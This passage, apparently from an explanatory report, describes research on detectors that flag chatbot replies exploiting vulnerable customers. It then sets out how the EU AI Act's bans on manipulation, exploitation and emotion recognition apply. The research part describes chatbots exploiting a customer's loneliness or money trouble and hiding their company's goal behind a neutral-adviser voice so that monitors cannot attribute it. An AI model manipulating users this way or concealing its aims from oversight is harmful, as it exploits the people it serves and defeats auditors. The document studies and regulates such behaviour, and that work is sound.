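An auditor or a website that hosts other companies' chatbots usually can't retrain the model or read its instructions, but may be able to read the conversations. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained small language models to distinguish replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The best model was 79% accurate when given only the reply and 83% accurate when also given the customer's message. Guessing would be 50% accurate, and general-purpose models without this training reached at most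 62%.

The detectors missed more exploitation when the customer really was vulnerable. A kind reply to someone in distress also mentions the distress, so comforting and exploitative sentences share most of their words. To test how much the customer's message mattered, the researchers replaced the situation the customer had disclosed with its opposite and left the reply unchanged. This changed whether the reply was labeled exploitative in 4,226 cases. A detector given only the reply could do no better than chance on these cases, while one also given the customer's message was 96% accurate.

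Proving that the company was responsible is harder. When the model was prompted to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, detectors trained on open goals could barely tell whether a push came from the company's instructions or from the model itself. Adding examples of hidden goals to the training data helped a great deal, but a company could invent a new way of hiding them. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms could require companies to register the goals they give their chatbots.

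### What EU law forbids

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, and companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of global annual revenue, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the bans. BABL AI's *EU Releases Draft Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under AI Act* notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

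Two of the bans concern exploitation directly. One covers subliminal and manipulative techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The other covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social and economic situation. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* gives the example of deceptive designs that manipulate users into large financial commitments. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

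These conditions leave gaps. A customer who is short of money might qualify as vulnerable because of their economic situation, but losing $270 by choosing the voucher may not count as significant harm. Loneliness and grief are not listed as vulnerabilities, so a case about the companion subscription might have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques.

A separate ban covers inferring emotions at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It applies only to systems that use biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* reports that the guidelines explicitly exclude systems that infer emotions from written text without biometric data. The guidelines do cover inferring intentions, according to the law firm Freshfields, and inferring emotions from keystrokes, according to HRD's *EU's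 new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*. This ban therefore stops an employer from inferring that an employee is angry from how they type, but not from what they write.

| Use | Does the emotion ban cover it? |
|---|---|
| An employer tracks employees' emotions by webcam or voice | Yes |
| An employer infers employees' emotions from keystrokes | Yes |
| An employer infers employees' emotions from the text of messages | No |
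| A call centre tracks customers' emotions by voice | No |
| A system detects a pilot's fatigue to prevent accidents | No |

A chatbot that infers loneliness from a question about leek soup falls outside the emotion ban both because it works from text and because its user is at home. It could still break one of the bans on exploitation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system the Act permits may still be unlawful under the EU's data protection rules.
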